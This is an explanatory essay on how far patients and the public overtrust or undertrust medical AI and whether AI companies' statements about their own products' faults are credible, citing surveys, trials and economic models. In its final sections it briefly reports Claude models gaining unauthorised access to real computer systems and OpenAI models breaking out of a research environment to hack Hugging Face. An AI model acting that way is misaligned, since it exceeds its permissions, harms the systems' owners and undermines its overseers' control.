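Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, proposes dividing the cases between AI and clinicians instead. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI would read the cases on which it was confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its prediction only when they themselves were unsure. This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, but Rainey's system gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

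## How far patients and the public overtrust and undertrust medical AI

Patients and the public also overtrust medical AI in some cases and undertrust it in others. They tend to believe wrong medical answers that are well written, and they rate good advice lower when they think an AI helped write it. They are less able than clinicians to notice either mistake, because most of them can't interpret a scan or recall how similar cases turned out.

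### What users say

In October 2025, 22% of American adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, a survey of 5,111 people. Of these users, 18% rated the information highly accurate, and 23% rated it not too accurate or not at all accurate. By comparison, 65% of people who got information from health care providers rated it highly accurate, and 48% of people who used major health websites gave the information there the same rating.

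In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reported that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as working out the cause of a symptom or understanding lab results. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% found it unhelpful.

The 22% leaves out people who rarely got health information from chatbots, while the 34% includes anyone who ever used one for a listed purpose, so these figures don't show that use rose by half in eight months. The figures also don't show that users came to think much better of chatbots, because Pew included the rare users when it asked about accuracy in 2025, and people can find a chatbot helpful without thinking it highly accurate, as when it suggests questions for their doctor.

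Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether they need a doctor. In Pew's 2026 survey, 15% of adults, or 44% of those who used chatbots for health, used one to help with that decision. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a similar result from the health research organisation KFF, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said that help with this decision was a major reason.

Since Pew didn't check the answers people received, its polls can't show whether they trusted them too much.

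### Wrong answers that people trust

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged 56% of the AI's answers accurate and 44% inaccurate. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a random selection of the doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers, without saying whether each came from a doctor or the AI.

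| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers and only slightly less than the accurate AI answers, so their trust had poor resolution. They called 87% of the inaccurate answers valid. At that rate, a reader would catch few of a chatbot's mistakes.

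The experiment doesn't show that people trust AI more than doctors, because participants didn't know which answers came from which. In a separate test, they guessed the source correctly only about half the time. Participants may also have rated the doctors' answers lower because of their style. Some were terse and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. The "inaccurate" group also included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" and none had marked wrong. Participants were only imagining being the patient, and someone who was really ill might have checked more carefully.

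GPT-3 is now a very old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes but also write better, so their remaining mistakes may be just as convincing.

### Good advice that people mark down

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, varied only the supposed author of the advice. Across two experiments, 2,280 people read answers to questions about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI, or both together, but ChatGPT had drafted all of them and a doctor had checked them.

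People rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI was involved, and in the second experiment they were less willing to follow it. The effects were small. In the first experiment, a random person who saw the doctor label would rate the advice more reliable than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At the end of the second experiment, the label made no clear difference to how many people saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice (19.3% of those who had read "doctor's" advice and 18.5% of those who had read "AI" advice).

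Part of what Reis and colleagues call an anti-AI bias could be sensible. Readers who can't check medical advice have to judge it partly by its source, and in 2024 they had reason to think a chatbot less reliable than a doctor. The equally low ratings for advice from an AI and a doctor together look more like real undertrust, because participants in the second experiment were told that a doctor had revised the advice.

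*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* provides stronger evidence of undertrust. In this US experiment, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor for a diagnosis and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. Telling some respondents that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than even specialist doctors raised their odds of choosing it by 48%, enough to move someone from a 50% chance of choosing it to about 60%. Many people therefore still chose the doctor after reading that the AI was more accurate, although some may have had reasons other than accuracy.

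Respondents' odds of choosing the AI clinic also rose by 25% when their doctor reported recommending it for some time and said the nurse had already confirmed available appointments, though neither statement gave any evidence that the clinic was accurate.

People may judge advice mainly by whether it fits what they already believe. In the survey experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. This could lead to both overtrust and undertrust. For example, a patient who thinks antibiotics cure colds might accept a chatbot's wrong advice to take them and reject its correct advice not to.

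### Good models, poor results

Even a model that can answer correctly may not help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. Participants read medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

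When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care.

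Much of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Across the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

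Doctors avoid some of these problems by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that gives the model a complete history doesn't measure how well the model can gather one.

The rest of the loss came after the model answered. In roughly half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the user didn't include one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that users listed, 39% were right, so users were barely better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones. One user explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

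Users would have scored about twice as well if they had copied down every condition the model mentioned, which gives some support to advocates of more trust. But the score would have risen because the researchers accepted any answer that included a relevant condition and did not penalise wrong ones, whereas a patient at home has to act on the list.

For a patient, the reliability that matters is how often people using the model reach the right decision. On these results, someone who reads that a model identifies a relevant condition 95% of the time, and expects to do equally well with it at home, would overestimate their chance of success by at least 60 percentage points. In the same conversation, they could also undertrust the model's output by dismissing a correct suggestion, even as they overtrust the model to help them.

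Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models know more medicine. They may also ask better questions, which could help more than the extra knowledge. But better test results may not mean that people do better with these models. In the trial, the models' results on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them, and simulated patients, played by another AI, did better than the real participants.

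### Chatbots and urgent cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked how soon the patient should get care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). Its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of its answers to clear emergencies, usually because it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice was too urgent in 65% of its answers to cases that needed only home care, mostly because it suggested a doctor's appointment.

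The 52% represents 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers.

The format of the test also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. In the original format, which made the models pick one of four letters and forbade questions, they recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers on the emergencies. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely,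 and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

Many of the free answers that counted as failures were fairly cautious, telling the patient to get seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar test came back high. The scoring treated this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe and disagreed with the original study about how urgent the asthma case was.

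The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail a real patient in an emergency. That doesn't make the product safe, because advice that depends on a blood sugar test works only if the patient has a meter, uses it, and comes back or acts on the result.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found behaviour that would make it hard for anyone to learn how far to trust ChatGPT Health. A crisis-support banner appeared in all 16 answers to a patient who reported suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal lab results. In borderline cases, adding that friends or family had played down the symptoms changed the recommended urgency more often, although most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable.

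Newer models have done better in tests, though results differ widely between products. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported on three chatbots' answers to questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, with 50 answers per chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In an older test of 37 emergency department cases, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in 22%. The two tests used different cases and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the models improved.

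Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to identify its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested leading chatbots on mental health cases. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

A chatbot can also give the right advice and then withdraw it. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, with an AI playing the patient. The chatbots recognised emergencies but backed down as the conversation went on. The developers fixed this before releasing the revised safety features or expanding the services. Since the simulated patients in Bean's trial behaved differently from real ones, nobody knows how often this would happen with real patients. Users might well prefer a chatbot that backs down, so their satisfaction is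 weak evidence that its advice is good.

### Self-diagnosis with AI

Some users say chatbots have made them better judges of their own symptoms. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms, and surveyed another 546. Interviewees mostly consulted AI when a symptom was worrying but not obviously serious, or when a doctor was hard to reach. One anxious user felt calmer afterwards. Another, who tended to put off going to hospital, went because the AI said the problem shouldn't wait.

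If the first user was healthy and the second was ill, both changes improved calibration, but Ding and Wang didn't check whether users were ill. To measure "calibrated illness appraisal", they asked people whether AI helped them judge how serious their symptoms were, and someone whom a chatbot had wrongly reassured could answer yes. The survey also included only people who had seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months, so it would have missed anyone who didn't see one in that time because a chatbot told them not to worry.

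The study offers better evidence about how chatbots affect trust in doctors. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated doctors 3.82 as a source of health information, AI chatbots 3.66 and search engines 3.26. People who rated the AI's explanations highly also tended to trust doctors more, and interviewees said it helped when the AI agreed with the doctor or explained what the doctor had meant. But after the AI suggested shingles, one interviewee lost confidence in a doctor who had ordered a breast examination. A second doctor later considered shingles plausible.

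Agreement between a chatbot and a doctor is useful evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. A patient who describes their symptoms in the terms a chatbot suggested may lead the doctor to repeat the chatbot's mistake. The doctor may not know to allow for this, because many interviewees hid their AI use, often for fear of seeming to distrust the doctor.

### Trust in doctors who use AI

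Patients also have to decide how much to trust a doctor who has consulted an AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in the doctor's decisions at 5.28 when the doctor used no AI and 5.37 when an AI only highlighted features of the images. When the AI also suggested a diagnosis, trust fell to 5.00. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not change significantly.

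A second experiment with 570 people varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. If the doctor looked at the output and the images together, trust was 0.64 points lower for an AI that suggested a diagnosis than for one that only highlighted features. The difference was only about 0.18 points if the doctor formed their own opinion first.

Many participants worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI, and the experiments on clinicians suggest this fear is reasonable. Their trust mostly recovered when the doctor took a precaution against overreliance. But nobody told them how accurate the doctor was with or without the AI, so the study can't show whether the 0.37-point drop in trust was too large or too small. Patients would be wrong to distrust a doctor for using a tool that had improved diagnosis in a good trial, as AI support did in Swedish breast screening. The participants were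 also young, averaging about 25, and older patients may react differently.

### Who bears the cost

Someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells to stay at home can die, while a needless visit to a doctor takes the patient's time and perhaps money, and may make other patients wait longer. Bean and colleagues note that developers may have an incentive to make chatbots overcautious, leaving health services to handle the extra visits. They found no significant sign of this in their trial, where participants tended to underestimate how urgent their cases were, with or without a chatbot.

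People who can't easily see a doctor can be harmed in a third way, by getting no advice at all. In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans without health insurance were more likely than insured people to get health information from chatbots, even after Pew accounted for age and income. In 2026, 22% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. But use depends on more than access to care, since 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults.

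Whether a chatbot helps depends on what people would do without it. It may help someone who would otherwise decide alone, but someone who would otherwise call a nurse may do worse with it.

Bean's trial found that chatbots did not help people choose the right level of care, but it used models from 2024, and its control group had access to good websites. To show that chatbots help uninsured people, a trial would have to compare current models with what those people do now. A needless hospital visit also costs more for someone who pays the whole bill, so an overcautious chatbot could harm uninsured people.

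### The direction of the public's error

Nobody can yet give a single figure for how far the public overtrusts or undertrusts medical AI, because none of these studies measured both how often people expected a chatbot's advice to be right and how often it was right for them.

Whether people trust medical AI too much or too little seems to depend on the task. People trust plausible but wrong answers too much when they don't know the source. When they know that an AI was involved, they trust sound advice slightly too little, and many would turn down an AI diagnosis even after hearing that it was more accurate than a specialist's. When people judge how urgent their symptoms are, trusting a reassuring answer too much is the more dangerous error, because they already tend to underestimate urgency.

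Whether people overtrust or undertrust medical AI probably also varies from person to person. In Pew's 2025 survey, 45% of those who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. In 2026, 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Frequent users therefore have more chances to follow a wrong answer, while people who avoid chatbots are more likely to miss a useful one. Frequent users may have learned from experience which questions a chatbot answers well, but Pew's figures can't show whether they have.

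The public is sceptical of chatbots for emotional support. In Pew's 2026 report, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 39% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. Many were unsure. Whether this scepticism is undertrust depends on how chatbots affect the lonely people who use them.

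## Whether a company can be believed about its own product's faults

Few patients or doctors can measure how often an AI system is wrong, but the company that sells it often can, because it has the test results, complaints and records of what users asked. The company also loses sales if it publishes something that puts people off. Anyone who wants calibrated trust therefore has to decide how far to believe a seller about its own product.

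A sceptic would say that a company can't be believed at all about its own product's faults, because it earns money when people use the product, whether or not the product works well. Outsiders can't check most of the company's claims. Worst of all, the company would say much the same about a worse product.

A credible statement gives its audience a reason to change their minds, because the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Even an honest company's praise of a good product isn't credible if dishonest rivals praise bad products in the same words.

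### What a seller's praise is worth

Suppose half of all AI products are reliable. Makers of reliable products always call them reliable, and makers of unreliable products do so 90% of the time. Out of 200 products, 100 reliable ones and 90 unreliable ones will be called reliable. If a customer knows only that a product's maker calls it reliable, the chance that it is reliable is therefore 100 in 190, or about 53%, only 3 points higher than before the customer heard the claim.

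If fines for false claims meant that companies praised only 30% of their unreliable products, praise would raise the chance that a product is reliable to about 77%. An outside test that passes 95% of reliable products and 20% of unreliable ones would raise it to about 83%, even if the company says nothing.

| What the customer learns | Reliable products it is true of | Unreliable products it is true of | Chance that the product is reliable |
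|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 50% |
| The maker praises it, with no penalty for lying | 100% | 90% | 53% |
| The maker praises it, with penalties for lying | 100% | 30% | 77% |
| It passed the outside test | 95% | 20% | 83% |

These percentages are invented, but the way they combine is general:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if true ÷ chance of the claim if false)

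Without penalties, a company's praise for its own product multiplies the odds that the product is good by only 1.11. A hundred advertisements from the same company don't apply that factor a hundred times, because a company that would run one advertisement for a bad product would run the other 99 too.

Customers can also misjudge how often companies praise bad products. Someone who thinks companies praise only 30% of bad products, when they praise 90%, will be 77% confident that a praised product is good, instead of 53%. They reason soundly but overtrust the product because they think too well of companies.

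A company's admission of a fault in its product is much stronger evidence than its praise. Suppose that 30% of companies whose diagnostic tool is bad at spotting rare diseases would admit it, and that 2% of companies without this fault would wrongly say they had it. If the chance that a tool has the fault is initially 50%, an admission raises it to 94%, while silence lowers it only to 42%. Customers can therefore believe a company's specific admissions while ignoring its praise. But "AI can make mistakes" is true of every product, and a company risks little by saying it, so customers learn almost nothing from it about any particular product.

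### Cheap talk

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the audience can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a speaker knows more than the listener but wants the listener to act a little differently than the listener would choose to, the speaker can credibly say only which range the truth lies in.

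In a simple version of their model, a tool's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Buyers want to know the true figure, and the company wants them to believe a figure 10 points too high. If buyers believed the exact figures it gave, a company whose tool was right 50% of the time would say 60%. Buyers would learn to subtract 10 points, so the company would say 70%, and buyers would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

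A company that wants buyers to overestimate its tool's accuracy by 10 points could still credibly send two vague messages, "poor" for accuracy below 30% and "good" for accuracy above it. Buyers would expect the midpoint of each range, 15% for "poor" and 65% for "good". If the tool is right 20% of the time, the company wants buyers to expect 30%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it truthfully says "poor". If the tool is right 40% of the time, the company wants buyers to expect 50%, so it says "good". Both messages are honest, but "good" covers everything from 30% to 100%. If the company wanted buyers to overestimate accuracy by 25 points or more, even these two messages would not be credible.

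Many companies want more sales, however good the product is. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a speaker who wants the same thing whatever the truth must benefit equally from every message it sends, because otherwise it would always send the most profitable one. Such a company can't use cheap talk to persuade people to buy more of a good product than of a bad one. But it might credibly say which of its two models is better at French, if it earns the same from both and has no reason to lie.

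Crawford and Sobel also showed that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A company could bring its interests closer to its customers' by compensating them for wrong answers. Customers would then have more reason to believe its claims, even if nobody could check them in advance.

### When sellers would reveal everything

Sellers behave differently if they can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a theory that Grossman and Milgrom each developed in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Under some conditions, the theory predicts that every seller except the worst will reveal what it knows, even if no law requires it.

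Suppose equal numbers of tools are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and each company has a certified test result it can publish or hide. If every company hides its result, buyers expect the average, 75%. The companies at 90% gain by publishing, which lowers the average among the silent companies to 70%, so the companies at 80% publish too. That lowers the average to 65%, and the companies at 70% publish. Only the companies at 60% are still silent, so buyers can work out that a silent company's tool is right 60% of the time.

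This reasoning fails if buyers can't tell whether a company has a result to hide. Suppose half the companies of each kind never ran the test. Buyers know that a silent company may have an excellent tool it never tested, so they expect its tool to score about 72%. Companies whose tools scored 60% or 70% now do better by saying nothing. If every company had to run the test, silent companies could no longer pass as untested, even if publishing the results remained voluntary.

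It also fails if buyers don't notice what is missing, as when a company publishes only the best three of 20 test results. It also requires that companies be unable to lie, which for most AI claims means someone else must certify the result. Real companies usually fall between the two theories, since they can lie but may be punished for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and provable claims as the two ends of a continuum. Fines move a claim away from the cheap-talk end, as in the earlier calculation.

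### Reputation and its limits

A company that expects to sell for decades may tell the truth to protect its reputation. Suppose a false claim would bring in an extra $20 million, and exposure would cost $100 million in lost business. Lying then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Exposure is likely if the company hides that its chatbot writes broken code, but much less likely if it hides that the chatbot misses early signs of a disease.

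Concern for reputation can also discourage candour. The first company to publish its error rate may look worse than rivals whose error rates are higher but unpublished. Owners who hope to sell shares soon may care more about this month's headlines than about being found out in five years.

Still, competition can help. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers with a reason to exaggerate told clients how much jars of coins were worth. They conclude that requiring advisers to disclose the conflict of interest can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But anyone can check a claim about a jar of coins by counting them, and a company can't win customers by being more accurate than its competitors if customers can't tell which company is more accurate.

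A speaker can also gain credibility by giving something up. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* builds on research into how speakers can sometimes convey more if they visibly waste money. An AI company's nearest equivalent is to delay a profitable product because of a fault. The lost profit makes the company's statement about the fault more believable, provided that the company would not have delayed the product anyway, for example because it wasn't ready.

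### Disclosing the conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two problems with the obvious remedy of telling people that the speaker has something to sell. People who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest generally don't discount the advice enough, and the adviser may exaggerate more after disclosing it. Disclosure can make advisers feel morally free to exaggerate, and it gives them a reason to do so if they expect listeners to discount what they say.

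Suppose an adviser normally overstates a tool's accuracy by 10 points, and the client believes the figure. After disclosing a payment from the toolmaker, the adviser overstates the accuracy by 20 points, and the client, now warier, subtracts 5. The client's estimate is now 15 points too high instead of 10. Cain and colleagues tested both explanations for the extra exaggeration in a later series of studies, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

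Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that conflicts of interest in medicine remain dangerous even when disclosed. The same may be true of AI companies, because many of their employees sincerely admire what they have built. They can mislead people without lying, so a listener who looks for signs of dishonesty won't find any.

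Customers know that OpenAI sells ChatGPT and that Anthropic sells Claude, but not how far this has distorted a particular claim. Moore makes the same point about doctors in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, and suggests trying to eliminate conflicts instead of merely disclosing them. A company can't eliminate its interest in its own sales, but it can let someone without that interest measure its product's faults.

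### Altman's advice not to trust ChatGPT so much

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a warning on the company's own podcast, one that seems to go against its interests. He found it interesting that people trusted ChatGPT so highly, given that AI "hallucinates", or makes things up. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he added, according to NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much*.

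Altman admitted that ChatGPT made errors and also said that its users trusted it too much, which few sellers ever say about a product. He would have been less likely to say this if ChatGPT almost never made things up, so there is some reason to believe him. But he didn't say which questions ChatGPT answered badly or how often, so a listener couldn't tell whether to doubt a recipe, a legal argument or the dose of a drug. Hallucinations were also well known by then, so admitting to them carried little risk.

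In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told journalists it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" and that the company billed it as giving "the best answer, every time". According to HLTH (2025), Altman also called GPT-5 "the best model ever for health" and said it could help people make decisions about their health care.

OpenAI's defence could be that the product had changed. It said that GPT-5 was more accurate than its earlier reasoning models and that it had trained the model to be more honest, according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. A better model deserves more trust, but it can beat all its predecessors on health questions and still be wrong often enough to hurt people. People had reason to check GPT-5's answers if they remembered the podcast, and reason to think checking was unnecessary if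 they remembered the launch, but they had no error rate to help them decide.

On the same podcast, Altman made a more useful statement about advertising. He said it would be a "trust destroying moment" if OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers in exchange for payment. He thus identified in advance conduct that should make customers stop trusting the company. This would be a strong commitment if outsiders could detect paid changes to the answers, but subtle changes would be difficult to detect.

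### Anthropic's "hard questions" advertisement

Anthropic has built much of its public image on talking about the dangers of AI. In July 2026 it launched a campaign with an advertisement made by the agency Mother, which it showed during a World Cup quarter-final. In the advertisement, voices ask troubling questions over grim pictures. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a burning house, then surveillance footage of a crowd as someone asks whether AI can be trusted. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the picture cuts to a cemetery. The advertisement ends with the line "There's hope in hard questions".

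Landymore accuses Anthropic of looking concerned in order to convince people that it is the industry's good guy. Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor and has an interest in mocking it, wrote "i thought this was satire". Others liked the advertisement, including Hall (2026), who found it "pretty captivating" in *Mother's new Anthropic ad*, a review for the advertising trade.

The charge of branding is largely fair. The advertisement is about the dangers of AI in general, and Anthropic could have run it unchanged even if Claude had been twice as likely to invent a medical reference. A viewer learns nothing about Claude's faults but may think Anthropic is unusually responsible. The campaign's website then connects the questions to the product: "We build Claude so that people and organizations can answer their own."

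However, branding can contain a real commitment. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic promised to report publicly on what it was doing about people's questions and to be clear about how it "might fall short" of its goals. The second promise is weaker than a promise to say where the company *has* fallen short. A company that was failing badly could satisfy it with a page of general caveats.

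Anthropic made a much more specific admission on 30 July, when it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it planned to work on a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A company whose models had stayed within their limits would have had no reason to report this, so people should believe that the incidents happened. The report is weaker evidence that there were only three, since outsiders can't see what Anthropic failed to notice or chose to leave out.

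### Baker's request and Amodei's reply

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei for helping to turn Americans against AI. Baker wrote that Amodei "should make an effort to be a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Baker blamed negative views of AI for opposition to data centres, and feared that these views would endanger America's lead in AI.

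Baker's request is reasonable if Amodei has exaggerated the risks, since someone who frightens people away from useful tools has some duty to correct the mistake. But Baker asked him to promote AI rather than describe it accurately. If Amodei praised AI because the industry needed it, listeners who knew this would have less reason to believe the praise, even where it was true.

Amodei replied on X that he thinks public hostility is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and not mainly due to warnings from AI leaders. In the post, which Willison reproduced, Amodei wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He called the industry's failure to deliver on its big promises the most accurate criticism of it. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei also argued that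 honesty about risks loses a company no more public trust than ignoring them does, and that social media clips make balanced statements look gloomy.

Polls that find little public confidence in AI companies fit Amodei's explanation, but they don't show what caused the distrust. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* gives the less flattering explanation that people distrust AI because it hasn't earned their trust. Amodei also has an interest in blaming something other than his own warnings.

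Amodei's proposed remedy, real achievements such as curing cancer, might not work either. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that the pharmaceutical industry constantly produces advances and is still among the least trusted industries. The employee expected people to judge AI companies on matters such as prices, lobbying and secrecy as well. People who suspect a company of cheating them doubt its motives, and a cure would only prove that the company is capable.

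The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic speaks against its own interests. Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and help smaller rivals. His examples were SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported and that he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and a proposal to control the pace of only the most advanced models. If such rules hurt Anthropic, its support for them is evidence that it takes the risks seriously.

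According to Kahn, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Exemptions for small companies count against this accusation. But the proposed rules would also bind Anthropic's large competitors, which might find compliance more expensive than a company that already employs many safety researchers. An outsider would have to estimate all these effects to know whether the proposals were against Anthropic's interests, so the proposals are weaker evidence than a plain admission that a product failed.

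### The airline comparison

Some critics think companies shouldn't talk about danger at all. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that Amodei's constant talk of safety makes people think of AI as unsafe. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes.

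Gioino takes these rules from the historian Richard Popp, whose study *Commercial pacification* describes how American advertisers treated the fear of flying as a marketing problem. According to UWM's *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight*, they saw it as a feminine fear and a symptom of an underdeveloped mind. Advertisers who see fear this way have no reason to ask whether passengers are right to be afraid.

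Popp's history shows what advertisers believed, but it doesn't measure how many passengers an airline would have lost by showing a mountain in an advertisement. Gioino's other example is Pan Am, which advertised its security in the 1980s during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. A bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people. Because Pan Am had told people that it was safe, its case is a better argument against unearned reassurance than against admitting danger. Airlines have also broken the rule. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they emailed passengers about cleaning and social distancing, according to *A study on sustainable air travel behavior*.

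Anthropic's warnings about AI don't seem to have driven away its customers. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the company's annualized revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Revenue might have grown faster with a more optimistic message, but Gioino notes that the company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers. Talk of danger could therefore put the public off AI while attracting businesses to the company that seems most worried about it.

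If Gioino is right that naming a danger drives away a company's customers, a company that does it anyway is making a sacrifice, and people have more reason to believe it. They have less reason if the warnings attract customers. A critic can't consistently say that Amodei's warnings are bad for business and also that they are only marketing, unless they mainly hurt other companies' business.

The comparison with airlines is also weak because crashes make the news, so airlines could leave danger out of their advertisements and the public would still learn of it. Most AI mistakes affect one person at a time, and that person may not notice. If AI companies followed the airlines' example, users might not hear about those mistakes from anyone.

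### Warnings that also advertise

Some warnings about AI also make the product sound impressive. A company that says its model could break into a bank is telling buyers that the model is highly skilled, but if it says the model sometimes breaks into computers when nobody asked it to, it is disclosing a serious fault. The same announcement may contain both messages.

OpenAI's statements of August 2026 are an example. After its models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. It also said an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework, though Astra had not taken part in the attack.

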